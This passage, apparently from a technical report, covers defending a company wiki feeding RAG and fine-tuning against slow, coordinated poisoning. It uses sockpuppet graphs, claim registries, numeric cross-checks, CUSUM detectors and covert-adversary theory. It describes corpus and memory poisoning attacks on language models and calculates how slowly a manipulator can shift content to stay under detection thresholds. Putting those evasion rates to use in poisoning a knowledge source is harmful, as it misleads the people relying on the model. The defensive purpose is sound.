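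Its precision of 69% is also too low for an automatic verdict, as Raszewski and De Kock acknowledge. Sockpuppets wrote about a third of the edits in their data. If they had written only 1%, about one flag in 24 would be correct at the same error rates. In its instructions for clerks, Wikipedia warns that "improbable things can happen by chance" and that an unfair block does harm that it cannot easily undo. For a similar reason, Wikimedia's researchers leaned towards software that gives checkusers a list of similar editors without declaring any of them guilty.

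### Testing an overlap against chance

A coordination graph compares all accounts at once rather than just two. Each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts that have edited the same rare pages or added the same rarely cited sources. Popular pages get little or no weight because almost everyone edits them. The rule in *An Army of Me* builds such a graph from IP addresses and treats every set of connected accounts as a group. One false line can therefore merge two unrelated groups, so an investigator should check each line before accusing a whole group.

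To decide whether an overlap is surprising, the investigator can start by asking how large it would be if both people picked pages at random. If one account has edited $a$ of the wiki's $N$ pages and another has edited $b$, the probability that they share at least $k$ is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{\min(a,b)}\frac{\binom{a}{j}\binom{N-a}{b-j}}{\binom{N}{b}}.$$

Suppose the company's wiki has 5,000 pages and 300 active accounts. If one account has edited 40 pages and another 50, they would share $40\times 50/5{,}000=0.4$ pages on average by chance. The probability that they would share five or more is about one in 24,000. But 300 accounts form 44,850 pairs, and if all were this active, chance alone would produce about two such overlaps.

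| Pages in common | Probability for one pair | Pairs expected by chance among 44,850 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.000041 | 1.8 |
| 6 or more | 0.0000022 | 0.10 |
| 7 or more | 0.00000009 | 0.004 |

A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of pairs, which gives about 0.0000011. Six shared pages just miss the corrected threshold, and seven pass it easily.

Even an overlap of seven pages may mean nothing, because people do not pick pages at random. If both accounts belong to the drug-safety team and edit only its 200 pages, they would share ten pages on average. *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, reports this problem in real data. ISD sorted more than 13,000 edits by 1,988 editors into 176 groups based on the meaning of the edits. Most groups corresponded to a single page or topic, and they did not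 reliably separate legitimate editors from the others.

The comparison therefore has to be with people who share the same interests. An investigator can shuffle the edits among the team's members many times, keeping the number of edits per person and per page the same, and count how often an overlap as large as the real one appears. Restricting the test to the team also reduces the correction, because twelve members form only 66 pairs, and this raises the threshold to about 0.0008. Shared sources may then be more informative than shared pages, for example if two accounts keep citing a small trial that none of their colleagues use. There could still be an honest reason, such as a manager sending them both the same article, so a link that passes the test is grounds for asking questions.

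### When language models write the edits

Writing style was easy to disguise even before language models. Solorio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which volunteers hid their own style or imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy, which made the best methods of the time for identifying authors less accurate. Language models make this nearly effortless and can give each account a different voice. They can also create false links between accounts, since honest colleagues who use the same assistant may start to write alike.

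Use of language models appears to be growing, but the evidence does not show how much they weaken style comparison. Bri and colleagues reported in October 2025 that edits by accounts blocked for using language models were doubling about every 100 days, though some of that growth could reflect stricter enforcement. Raszewski and De Kock had not tested their method on generated text. Wiki Education, which supports students who edit Wikipedia, describes good experiences with a commercial detector of AI text in *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, but it has no good way to tell how much the detector misses. Even a perfect detector would not link edits to a person, because it would identify only that a model was used.

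For now, it seems safer to give writing style less weight than timing, pages, sources and technical data. A manipulator can use a language model to change their style, but that doesn't change the address they log in from, although a careful manipulator can change that separately.

### Credentials, suppliers and batches

A company usually knows which employee is behind each login, so sockpuppets are harder to create on its wiki than on Wikipedia. The hidden connection is more likely to be a stolen password, a shared service account or a supplier that delivers files under several names. The defender can group documents by upload credential, supplier, web domain and upload batch. A document can belong to several groups, and two groups that repeatedly add the same rare material are worth testing in the same way as two accounts.

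Once the groups exist, the defender can limit the influence of each. A RAG system could accept at most two of its ten passages from any one supplier, so that five planted texts from that supplier could not fill half the prompt. In a fine-tuning stream, the developer could count no more than $c$ votes from each group, so that a group with $n_g$ votes has a weight of

$$w_g=\min(n_g,c).$$

In a simulation by Hillel and colleagues, one user could implant false facts with a few hundred interactions, so a cap on each user's votes might help. If the attack needed 300 votes and the cap were 20 per training round, the user would need 15 accounts to finish in one round. A patient user could instead keep one account and spread the votes over 15 rounds. The cap therefore has to apply to a group's total over many rounds, preferably for each topic. It also works only if the developer recognises when several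 accounts belong to one person.

Limiting the passages from each source could also make room for worse ones, since the best source on a drug may be a single department. A cap would not help with the Dorvexin page either, because one altered passage is enough to give the wrong advice when no correct version remains.

Experiments on document stores and agent memories support parts of this approach. Gao and colleagues' source weighting helped against falsehoods split across several records but did little against explicit ones. Xu and colleagues' removal by source removed all the planted content, but also most of the honest content. Both experiments relied on correct source labels, and neither tried to link sources that hid their connection or to cap a group's total influence. The case for using those two steps against slow manipulation therefore still comes from research on sockpuppets.

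## Tracking what the corpus claims, not only which documents changed

The company may never find out which accounts behind the Dorvexin edits belong together, but it can still notice the result because all forty edits bear on a few claims about one drug. To follow those claims, software or a person breaks each document into short statements and stores each as a record with an entity, an attribute, a value, a source and a date. In January the record would be Dorvexin (entity), use in kidney disease (attribute), must not take (value), drug-safety page (source) and 10 January (date).

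A claim registry is a database of such records. Whenever a document changes, the system extracts its claims again and compares each value with earlier values and with those in independent sources. The page's edit history has forty entries, many of them about references or layout, but the registry might show only four changes to the kidney claim, which a pharmacist could read in a minute. The registry also combines statements from different documents, so spreading the edits over the safety page, the FAQ and the staff training slides would not hide them.

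### Why embeddings miss a changed number

Comparing the embeddings of the old and new text, which a RAG system computes anyway, is a poor way to detect changed numbers. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) tested this on 174 pairs of original and changed text, made by altering figures in 12 passages in the style of government guidance. Changing a tax deduction by $50,000 left the similarity at 0.9998, where 1 means identical. A detector that raised an alarm whenever the similarity fell by 0.05 would have caught none of the pairs. At a threshold of 0.02, it would have caught one pair with one embedding model and three with another. The size of the change had little effect on the similarity. With the first model, it fell by an average of 0.0011 both for changes of less than 1% and for changes of more than 100%.

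Averaging is a large part of the reason. Many embedding models compute a list of numbers $h_i$ for each of the $n$ words in a passage and then average these lists:

$$\eta(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i.$$

If an edit replaces $t$ of a passage's $n$ words and shifts each replaced word's list by at most $B$, the average shifts by at most $tB/n$. Changing one figure in a 200-word passage therefore shifts the average by at most $B/200$. $B$ does not grow with the size of the error, because the model treats "15" and "65" as two different words, not as quantities fifty apart.

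Patil presents this as a theorem about all embeddings of this type, but the proof assumes that the numbers for the unchanged words stay the same. In current models those numbers also depend on the neighbouring words, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) independently found the same weakness in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*. They gave 13 embedding models questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number, for example 20% and 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Like a figure, a word such as "must" is a small part of a passage, so embeddings would probably miss the first Dorvexin edit too, though neither study tested this.

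### Checking the figures themselves

Patil's RAGShield system extracts figures directly. It searches each sentence for amounts, percentages and dates in the formats commonly used in US government documents. It then uses 120 patterns to find the entity that each figure describes, such as the standard deduction, and 16 more to find qualifiers such as "single filer". When a worksheet line names no entity, the system uses one from a nearby sentence.

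When a new figure arrives, the system looks up the same entity, qualifier and unit in other sources. If $m$ of $k$ other sources give the same value, the agreement is $\kappa=m/k$. With at least two other sources, the system accepts the figure if $\kappa$ is above 0.8, treats it as suspicious if $\kappa$ is 0, and calls it disputed in between. The figure is also suspicious if the only other source disagrees. For example, if three documents put the standard deduction at 15,000 dollars and a new one puts it at 15,500, the system blocks the new passage.

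A separate component keeps a calendar of expected updates. For instance, American tax figures change on 1 January after an announcement in October or November, so a change in June raises an alarm even if every other document agrees.

For the main test, Patil filled the registry from 2,742 passages in five publications of the US Internal Revenue Service. The passages contained 2,205 figures for 199 combinations of entity, qualifier and unit, 86 of which appeared in at least two passages. Patil then made five false versions of each of the 86, four by adding 1, 100, 500 or 1,000 dollars and one by cutting the figure about 3% to imitate an outdated one. RAGShield flagged all 430 altered claims, while a detector that used only embeddings missed 351.

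The test's design contributed a lot to the perfect score. Every altered claim had another passage to contradict it, but 113 of the 199 combinations had no such passage. Two sections of one publication could count as two sources, although someone who can edit one section can probably edit the other. The same author wrote the attacks and the patterns, and kept adding patterns using these same publications until the system found an entity for 99.8% of the figures, up from 40.5%. That percentage doesn't measure how often the entity was correct. In a separate test, the system missed amounts spelled out in words. The experiment is good evidence that comparing figures works once a program has found them in text it was built to read.

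False alarms are a bigger unknown. Patil tested for them on 100 Wikipedia passages that contained no government figures, so the system raised no alarms because it had nothing to check. In real use, the first document with next year's deduction could contradict every older one. The calendar should help, but it had only eight tests, and it lets through any change that arrives in the right weeks. Detecting figures that drift slightly at each annual update, as a slow manipulator would want, remains future work.

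Tax guidance is also unusually easy to track, because the same figures recur in many documents, in standard formats, and change on known dates. Drug doses, which Patil suggests as another use, are fairly similar. But the advice on Dorvexin and kidney disease contains no number and has no annual update.

### Confirmation from outside the corpus

Comparing a corpus with itself is useless if the manipulator has changed every copy of a claim. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) propose looking for traces in other systems. They studied a database with 42 million entries about a company's software, which AI agents consult to check, for example, whether a piece of code is secure. When programmers really fix a security flaw, the code changes too, and there is usually a review or a task record. If an entry goes from unsafe to safe with no matching change elsewhere, something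 is probably wrong. If someone softens a warning about Dorvexin, the matching change would be a new version of the official prescribing information. Without one, the edit is worth questioning, even if its summary sounds sensible.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did not test this check, but some of their other experiments bear on it. When they altered an existing entry and showed three language models its state before and after, the models still accepted the false version in 88 of 89 trials, treating the change as a normal update. Access to a contradicting source worked much better. The team added an invented security function to the database and let the models search the actual code, where it did not exist. Two models then stopped trusting the database altogether, and the third trusted it in two of eight trials, whereas all three had always trusted it without the search. These trials were few,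 and they tested an invented entry, not an altered one. In another trial, an agent found no trace of the function in the task records but dismissed its absence on the grounds that not every change gets recorded there. It seems safer to have a fixed rule raise the alarm than to rely on a model to detect the manipulation.

Where no linked system exists, the defender has to compare documents. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, do this at the moment a user asks a question. One component turns the ten retrieved documents into cards with an entity, a relation, an object and a source, such as coltsfoot, supports, sleep. Another component, which sees only the cards, gives each claim a risk of

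$$R=I\,(1-S).$$

Here $S$ is the share of other documents' claims about the same entity that agree with the claim, and $I$ measures how much the answer changes when the claim is removed. The system rejects claims with a risk above 0.65. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and support of 0.1 has a risk of 0.81, so the system rejects it. If its support rises to 0.5, the risk falls to 0.45 and the claim passes.

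This check rejected 86% of the claims from planted documents. Across five sets of questions, the share of answers that endorsed the false claim fell from 27.5% in ordinary RAG to 2.1%. However, the system also declined to answer 40% of questions when the collection contained no planted documents. When planted documents corroborated each other, they passed the check 70.3% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that such cases require evidence from outside the collection.

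Copying can spoil a majority vote without any coordinated planting. Suppose five documents state the same fact, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least three are wrong is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.1^{j}\,0.9^{5-j}\approx 0.009.$$

Now suppose that two of them, the FAQ and the training slides, copy their text from the wiki. Whenever the wiki is wrong, three of the five are wrong, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time, about twelve times as often as before. A manipulator who edits only the wiki would outvote both the prescribing information and the original trial report.

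The vote should therefore count origins instead of documents, so that the wiki and its two copies share one vote and lose two to one. References can also conceal a shared origin. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) examined 1,000 articles in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI company xAI's language model, and found 269 citations to Grokipedia itself across 29 of them.

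### Claims without numbers

Most of the Dorvexin edits don't change any figures. Some change the hedging, which a registry can store fairly easily because "must not", "should not" and "can" form a rough scale. Omissions are harder to track because the new version contains no sign of what is missing, so the system has to compare the full lists of claims from before and after the edit. It should also record where on the page each claim appears. When an editor moves the figures on kidney injury to an appendix, every claim is still on the page, but a model that retrieves only the main section no longer receives those figures.

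*WikiSTAR* (Ehrlich, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models recognise changes of this kind. The system splits each version of a scientific Wikipedia article into sections, pairs every edited section with its previous version, and labels the difference. The researchers compared these labels with human judgements on 1,387 edits. The table gives the F-measure for one of the two best models and for agreement between human annotators on 104 edits.

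| Kind of change | Language model | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Academic reference added | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Academic reference removed | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Scientific information removed | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Scientific clarification added | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Change in scientific narrative | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Slow manipulation would often be a change in narrative, the kind of edit that people and the model both found hardest to recognise. Only 54% of the edits the model labelled as narrative changes actually were, and many of the others were clarifications. The test contained just 53 real narrative changes, and Ehrlich and colleagues had deliberately included more scientific edits than a normal page history contains. Real narrative changes would be rarer in a full history, so the model's precision would tend to be lower than 54%.

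Tone is also hard to measure. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) reviews the usual ways of measuring it against Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) rule. Sentiment analysis, which scores text as positive or negative, usually can't distinguish a neutral report of a death from hostile wording about something harmless. Lists of politically loaded phrases work only for particular topics. In one study, 60% of English Wikipedia's articles on American politics contained none of the listed phrases. Models trained on editors' corrections of biased language do well on Wikipedia but may do poorly on a company wiki, because Wikipedia's style is so distinctive. Johnson and colleagues urge caution about using language models as judges, partly because most of them have Wikipedia in their training data. They also warn against reading edits in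 isolation, since criticism removed from one article may have moved to an article of its own.

The mix of cited sources is easier to put into numbers. Mehdizadeh and colleagues sorted citations into eight types, such as academic work, journalism and company publications, and measured differences with the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two sets of shares $P$ and $Q$ with the average $M=(P+Q)/2$, this is

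$$D=\sqrt{\frac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical mixes and about 0.83 for mixes with no types in common. For 69 Grokipedia articles, the median distance between November 2025 and September 2026 was 0.10.

Those articles typically had around 300 citations. On a short page, changing one citation affects the measure much more. If the Dorvexin page has six academic references, three official ones and one from the manufacturer, replacing one academic reference with another from the manufacturer gives a distance of 0.10. But replacing the large trial with the small one gives 0, because both are academic. A registry therefore needs to store the individual sources behind each claim and, for trials, the number of patients.

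Classifying the sources also introduces errors. Two language models agreed on the type of 82% of the citations in a sample. Two human coders agreed with each other on 90% of the citations where the models agreed, but on only 30% of those where the models disagreed. Ratings of political leaning also have low coverage. Johnson and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could find such a rating for only 16.6% of 29 million Wikipedia citations.

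### Comparing versions a year apart

Five successive wordings of the Dorvexin advice show why the distance between the compared versions matters. The levels are 0 (forbidden), 1 (advised against), 2 (allowed on specialist advice), 3 (allowed) and 4 (recommended).

| Month | Wording | Level | Change from previous wording | Change from January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Patients with kidney disease must not take Dorvexin. | 0 | – | – |
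| March | Patients with kidney disease should not take Dorvexin. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| June | Patients with kidney disease should not take Dorvexin without specialist advice. | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| September | Patients with kidney disease can take Dorvexin with close monitoring. | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| December | We recommend Dorvexin for patients with kidney disease, with routine monitoring. | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A reviewer who compares each wording with the previous one sees four modest changes, and an alarm set for jumps of two levels would never go off. Comparing the January and December wordings directly shows that the advice has reversed.

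Comparing distant versions also helps when scores are unreliable. Suppose the errors in the assigned levels are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The error in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times0.7\approx1$, however far apart the versions are. The change between neighbouring versions is about as large as this error, while the change since January is four times as large. A weak label such as "change in scientific narrative" might therefore work better on versions a year apart than on single edits, but Ehrlich and colleagues tested it only on an edited section and its previous version.

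Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, compared yearly versions of 63 English Wikipedia articles by hand, all on topics linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and extremism. Steinsson took a stable version of each article's opening section from the end of each year up to 2020 and rated it on a five-point scale, from treating the fringe view as normal to stating as fact that it was wrong. Older articles tended to begin near the end of the scale that treated the fringe view as normal, and none moved towards it. The early article on homeopathy described what advocates and critics believed, whereas by 2020 its first line called homeopathy pseudoscientific. Steinsson traces the shift to open disputes over the neutrality rule and the departure of editors who lost them. Yearly comparison can reveal a gradual change, but not whether anyone acted in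 bad faith.

If the system always compares a page with last month's version, the baseline drifts along with the text. It would be better to compare each page with its versions from a month and a year ago and with the last version that a qualified person checked in full. The system should replace that approved version only after a new check against the evidence. A monthly run over the company's 5,000 pages would mean 15,000 comparisons, which is manageable for software.

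A copy that the manipulator can't change can also serve as the baseline. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 1.9 million articles from Russian Wikipedia with those in Ruwiki, a website that copied them and modified the content to conform to Russian law. The study uses the differences to identify the main topics of manipulation and estimate their extent. This was possible because the original was still available. A company can make the same kind of comparison if it keeps old versions of its wiki where its editors can't change them.

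## Adding up weak signals over time

Comparing January's wording with December's works when the text has moved along a clear scale. Most warning signs are noisier, such as a slightly raised revert score, one more softened sentence than usual, or a strong reference swapped for a weak one. The defender needs a rule for adding up these signals and deciding when the sum is too large to be chance. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1920s, when factories wanted to notice a process drifting out of adjustment. Their theory can be used to calculate fairly exactly how slow a manipulation must be to escape detection. But the studies below tested it with mathematics and simulated numbers, not with edits.

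### A running total of evidence

Suppose the defender computes one number a day for a page or a group of pages, such as the average revert score of the day's edits. Subtracting the average for normal days and dividing by their standard deviation turns it into a daily score $x$, which varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that manipulation raises the average to $\mu$ and leaves the spread alone. The evidence from one day is then the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the score is under manipulation than on a normal day. For bell-shaped scores it is

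$$\ell(x)=\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}=\mu x-\frac{\mu^2}{2},$$

where $f_0$ describes normal scores and $f_1$ manipulated ones. With $\mu=1$, this is just $x-0.5$. A score of 1.5 adds 1 to the evidence for manipulation, and a score of 0 takes away 0.5.

CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running total of this evidence and never lets it fall below zero:

$$W_n=\max\{0,\;W_{n-1}+\ell(x_n)\},\qquad W_0=0.$$

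It raises an alarm when $W_n$ passes a threshold $b$. In the following example, $\mu=1$, $b=4$, and manipulation begins on day 5.

| Day | Score $x$ | Evidence $x-0.5$ | Running total $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.9 |
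| 9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.1 (alarm) |

No single day looks alarming, since about one normal day in 22 scores above 1.7, the highest score in the table. The total still passes the threshold after six days because the scores keep deviating in the same direction.

The reset at zero prevents good behaviour from building up credit. Without it, the total on day 10 would be only 2.3, because the first four days would have left it at −1.8. Normal days lower the total by 0.5 on average, so a quiet year would leave a page at about −180. A manipulator could then raise the total by about 180 before anyone noticed.

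The threshold determines the false-alarm interval, the average time between alarms when nothing is wrong. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives a lower bound of $e^b$ days on this interval for a threshold of $b$. A threshold of 4 therefore guarantees at least 55 days, and a threshold of $\log 3{,}650\approx 8.2$ is enough for ten years. The guarantee assumes that normal days are independent of each other and that the defender has described them correctly. Because edits come in bursts, it would be safer to run the detector on a few years of old data that someone has checked and measure how often it raises false alarms.

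Two older methods are simpler than CUSUM. Walter Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm when a single score is extreme. If the chart is set to give one false alarm in ten years, its limit is about 3.46 standard deviations, and it takes an average of 142 days to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation and almost seven years to detect a shift of 0.1. A moving average does better because averaging over $w$ days divides the noise by $\sqrt w$, but the user has to choose $w$. A shift of 0.1 moves a 30-day average by about half of its standard deviation and a 365-day average by almost two, but the longer window reacts slowly to a large shift. CUSUM has no fixed window because its total always covers the period with the strongest evidence of manipulation.

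### The classical result on delay

Detection delay is the average time from the start of a manipulation to the alarm. It depends on the divergence $D$ between manipulated and normal scores, which is the average evidence that one manipulated day provides:

$$D=\int f_1(x)\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx.$$

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, for a fixed kind of change and a long false-alarm interval $\gamma$, the shortest possible worst-case delay is about

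$$\frac{\log\gamma}{D}.$$

Intuitively, the formula holds because the total has to climb to about $\log\gamma$ and climbs by $D$ a day. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal, meaning that no other rule with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay.

For bell-shaped scores, $D=\mu^2/2$. With a ten-year interval, a shift of 1 should therefore take about $8.2/0.5\approx16$ days to find. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the interval, a defender can extend the interval to a hundred years and add less than five days to the delay. A manipulator can delay detection much longer by using a smaller shift, because the evidence per day depends on the square of the shift. A shift of 0.1 provides one hundredth as much evidence per day, so the formula gives a delay of 1,640 days.

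CUSUM is the best choice for the worst case, a change on the first day of monitoring, when the total is still zero. In Halme and Koivunen's simulation, the closely related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure was quicker when the change came later. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting days, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest. A manipulation may well begin years after monitoring does, so Shiryaev–Roberts is worth trying.

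### An opponent who knows the false-alarm interval

Lorden's result treats the manipulation as fixed while the false-alarm interval grows. A person can adapt instead. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analysed an opponent who knows $\gamma$ and chooses the size of the change accordingly. They proved that everything depends on the product $\gamma D$, roughly the total evidence that would build up over one false-alarm interval. For small changes of the kind they studied, the delay behaves as follows:

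- If $\gamma D$ grows without limit, the delay is about $\log(\gamma D)/D$, which is still much shorter than $\gamma$.
- If $\gamma D$ settles at a constant, so that $D$ shrinks like $1/\gamma$, the delay is a fixed fraction of $\gamma$.
- If $\gamma D$ shrinks to zero, the delay is about $\gamma$ itself.

Once $D$ is as small as $1/\gamma$, the detection delay grows in proportion to the interval between false alarms. A real alarm then comes hardly sooner than a false one would have, so a reviewer has little reason to believe it. Ramtin and colleagues call an opponent who keeps $D$ this small "covert".

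An earlier paper, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, treats evidence that flows in continuously, for which exact formulas exist. With threshold $h$, the false-alarm interval and the delay are

$$\gamma=\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^{h}-h-1\right),\qquad \text{delay}=\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^{-h}+h-1\right).$$

To use them, the defender fixes $\gamma$, solves the left-hand equation for $h$ and substitutes it into the right-hand one. For $\gamma=3{,}650$ days and $\mu=0.1$, the left-hand equation becomes $e^h-h-1=18.25$, so $h\approx3.11$ and the delay is $200\times2.152\approx430$ days. The table includes this shift and three others. Total displacement is the daily shift multiplied by the delay, a rough measure of how much the manipulator achieves before the alarm.

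| Daily shift (standard deviations) | Threshold $h$ | Delay (days) | Total displacement | Delay by Lorden's formula (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 430 | 43 | 1,640 |
| 0.055 | 2.2 | 840 | 46 | 5,420 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 2,530 | 25 | 164,000 |

Lorden's formula is not meant for shifts as small as the one in the last row. It gives a delay of 450 years there, which is impossible for a detector that raises a false alarm every ten years.

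A moderate rate does the most harm. At a shift of 1, the detector stops the manipulator within two weeks. At 0.01, the manipulator has about seven years but does very little each day. Harm peaks at a shift of about 0.055, but a manipulator who picks half or twice that shift still does total harm of about 42. Keeping $\gamma$ secret therefore offers little protection, because a rough guess is enough.

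The 13 days are approximate because the continuous formula ignores that scores arrive once a day, and with a shift of 1 the running total can jump well past the threshold in one step. More importantly, each row applies only to a detector tuned to exactly that shift. In a CUSUM tuned to $\mu$, a real shift of less than $\mu/2$ makes the total drift downwards even during the manipulation. With the same ten-year interval, a detector tuned to 1 would need about 1,250 days to find a shift of 0.1, almost three times the 430 days in the table. One remedy is to run three detectors at once, tuned for example to 1, 0.1 and 0.03. Each then needs a false-alarm interval of about thirty years to keep the combined interval near ten, which raises the delay for a shift of 0.1 from 430 to about 620 days.

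### The square-root law

The largest total displacement grows with the square root of the false-alarm interval. To stay covert, a manipulator has to keep $D=\mu^2/2$ near $1/\gamma$, so the daily shift can be no larger than some multiple of $1/\sqrt\gamma$. Over a time proportional to $\gamma$, such shifts add up to a multiple of

$$\gamma\times\frac{1}{\sqrt\gamma}=\sqrt\gamma.$$

Under the continuous formulas, the most a manipulator can achieve is about $0.77\sqrt\gamma$, or 46 when $\gamma$ is 3,650. Quadrupling the false-alarm interval $\gamma$ doubles this maximum.

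The same law appeared earlier in research on hidden messages. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) studied a sender who transmits over a noisy radio channel while a warden tries to detect the transmission. They proved that the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to $\sqrt n$ in $n$ uses of the channel. If the sender tries to transmit more, then as $n$ grows either the warden detects it or the receiver can't read the message reliably. They point to a similar law for messages hidden in images and other files, where a sender can safely alter about $\sqrt n$ of $n$ symbols. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) proves another version for extra jobs secretly inserted into a queue. Around $\sqrt n$ of them can go undetected over $n$ busy periods, but a larger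 number is detectable.

The argument in Bash and colleagues' paper does not depend on CUSUM or any other particular test. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a false alarm and $\beta$ the probability of a miss after $n$ independent observations. For every possible test,

$$\alpha+\beta\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\frac{nD}{2}},$$

and pure guessing gives $\alpha+\beta=1$. For a shift in bell-shaped scores, the square root equals $\mu\sqrt n/2$. If a manipulator shifts the daily score by 0.0033 for ten years, then $\alpha+\beta$ is at least 0.9 whatever the defender does with those scores, although the shifts add up to 12 standard deviations. Cleverer statistics can't recover evidence that the scores don't contain.

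Wikis are easier to defend than radio channels in one respect, because the manipulator needs a fixed result. On the Dorvexin page, that result is a recommendation of the drug. If getting there takes a displacement of 100 and the detector stops most attempts before 46, making the changes more slowly doesn't help. But the law applies to displacement in the score, and a poorly designed score may barely change even when the page's advice reverses.

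### What the defender can change

The false-alarm interval is the easiest thing to change. If the company accepts a false alarm every year instead of every ten years, the delay for a shift of 0.1 falls from 430 days to about 137, and the largest total displacement falls from 46 to 15. In exchange, the company has to investigate about nine more false alarms per decade for each series it monitors. That extra work is worthwhile for a page on drug safety, but it would be a heavy load for every page on the wiki.

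A less noisy score also shortens the delay. Halving the noise makes a shift of 0.1 count as 0.2, which cuts the delay from 430 days to about 170.

The choice of what to add up can matter even more. Suppose, as before, that the company's wiki receives 10,000 edits a year and that 5% of honest edits soften a statement, as do twenty of the forty Dorvexin edits. If the defender counts softening edits across the whole wiki, honest staff make 500 a year, or 1.37 a day with a standard deviation of about 1.17. Twenty extra edits a year raise the daily average by only 0.047 standard deviations. With a ten-year false-alarm interval, CUSUM would take about 990 days to detect the change.

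Suppose the defender keeps a separate total for each page, updated with every edit. The log-likelihood ratio also works for yes-or-no labels. In a detector tuned to a softening rate of 20%, each softening edit adds $\log(0.20/0.05)=1.39$, and any other edit adds $\log(0.80/0.95)=-0.17$. A threshold of $\log 100{,}000\approx11.5$ allows at most about one false alarm per 100,000 honest edits, or ten years of honest edits across the whole wiki. Half of the Dorvexin edits soften the text, so the page's total rises by about 0.61 per edit and reaches the threshold after roughly 19 edits, in late June. At that point, the page still advises against the drug unless a specialist agrees.

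This example assumes nearly perfect labels, which no current model provides. If the software marked 15% of honest edits and only 35% of hostile ones as softening, each hostile edit would provide 0.12 of evidence on average. The alarm would then need about 94 edits, more than twice the 40 that the manipulator needs.

### Pooling related pages

A manipulator can keep each page's total low by spreading the changes over many pages. The defender can respond by adding the pages up. Take $N$ related pages with independent scores $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the same period, and let

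$$z=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i,$$

which again has a standard deviation of 1 when nothing is wrong. If someone shifts 100 pages by 0.2 each, the average $z$ is $100\times0.2/10=2$ after one period. After four periods the combined value is 4, which chance alone would exceed about once in 32,000 tries. One of these pages alone would need 400 periods to reach the same value.

The calculation fails if the pages share noise, and they usually do. A new page template, an updated scoring model or a week in which the whole safety team is at a conference moves every score at once. Suppose that any two pages have a correlation of $\rho=0.1$, which looks harmless. The standard deviation of $z$ is then not 1 but

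$$\sqrt{1+(N-1)\rho}=\sqrt{1+99\times0.1}\approx3.3.$$

A value of 4 now occurs by chance in about one period in nine. If the defender corrects for the shared noise, the evidence from one period falls from 2 standard deviations to 0.6. The 100 pages provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and adding more pages hardly helps because the shared noise does not average out.

Halme and Koivunen mention whitening, a standard remedy that uses the known correlations to turn the scores into independent ones. Whitening does not recover the lost evidence here, because a manipulation that moves all 100 pages equally looks just like the shared noise. The defender needs a comparison group, such as 100 pages on unrelated drugs that have the same shared noise and that nobody has tampered with. Subtracting their average score removes the shared noise, and the manipulation then stands out by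 1.5 standard deviations after one period and by 3 after four.

Manipulators may also start on different pages at different times. For this case, Halme and Koivunen recommend computing a separate CUSUM for each page and adding the totals, so that each page can contribute regardless of when its manipulation began.

### A few altered pages among many

If only five pages in 100 have changed, adding up the evidence from all 100 mostly adds noise, while looking only at the most suspicious page ignores the evidence from the other four. David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed a method for such cases, called higher criticism, in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004). They reviewed it in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014).

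Higher criticism starts from a p-value for each page, the probability that an honest page would look at least this suspicious. It sorts the values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(N)}$, and asks whether there are too many small ones:

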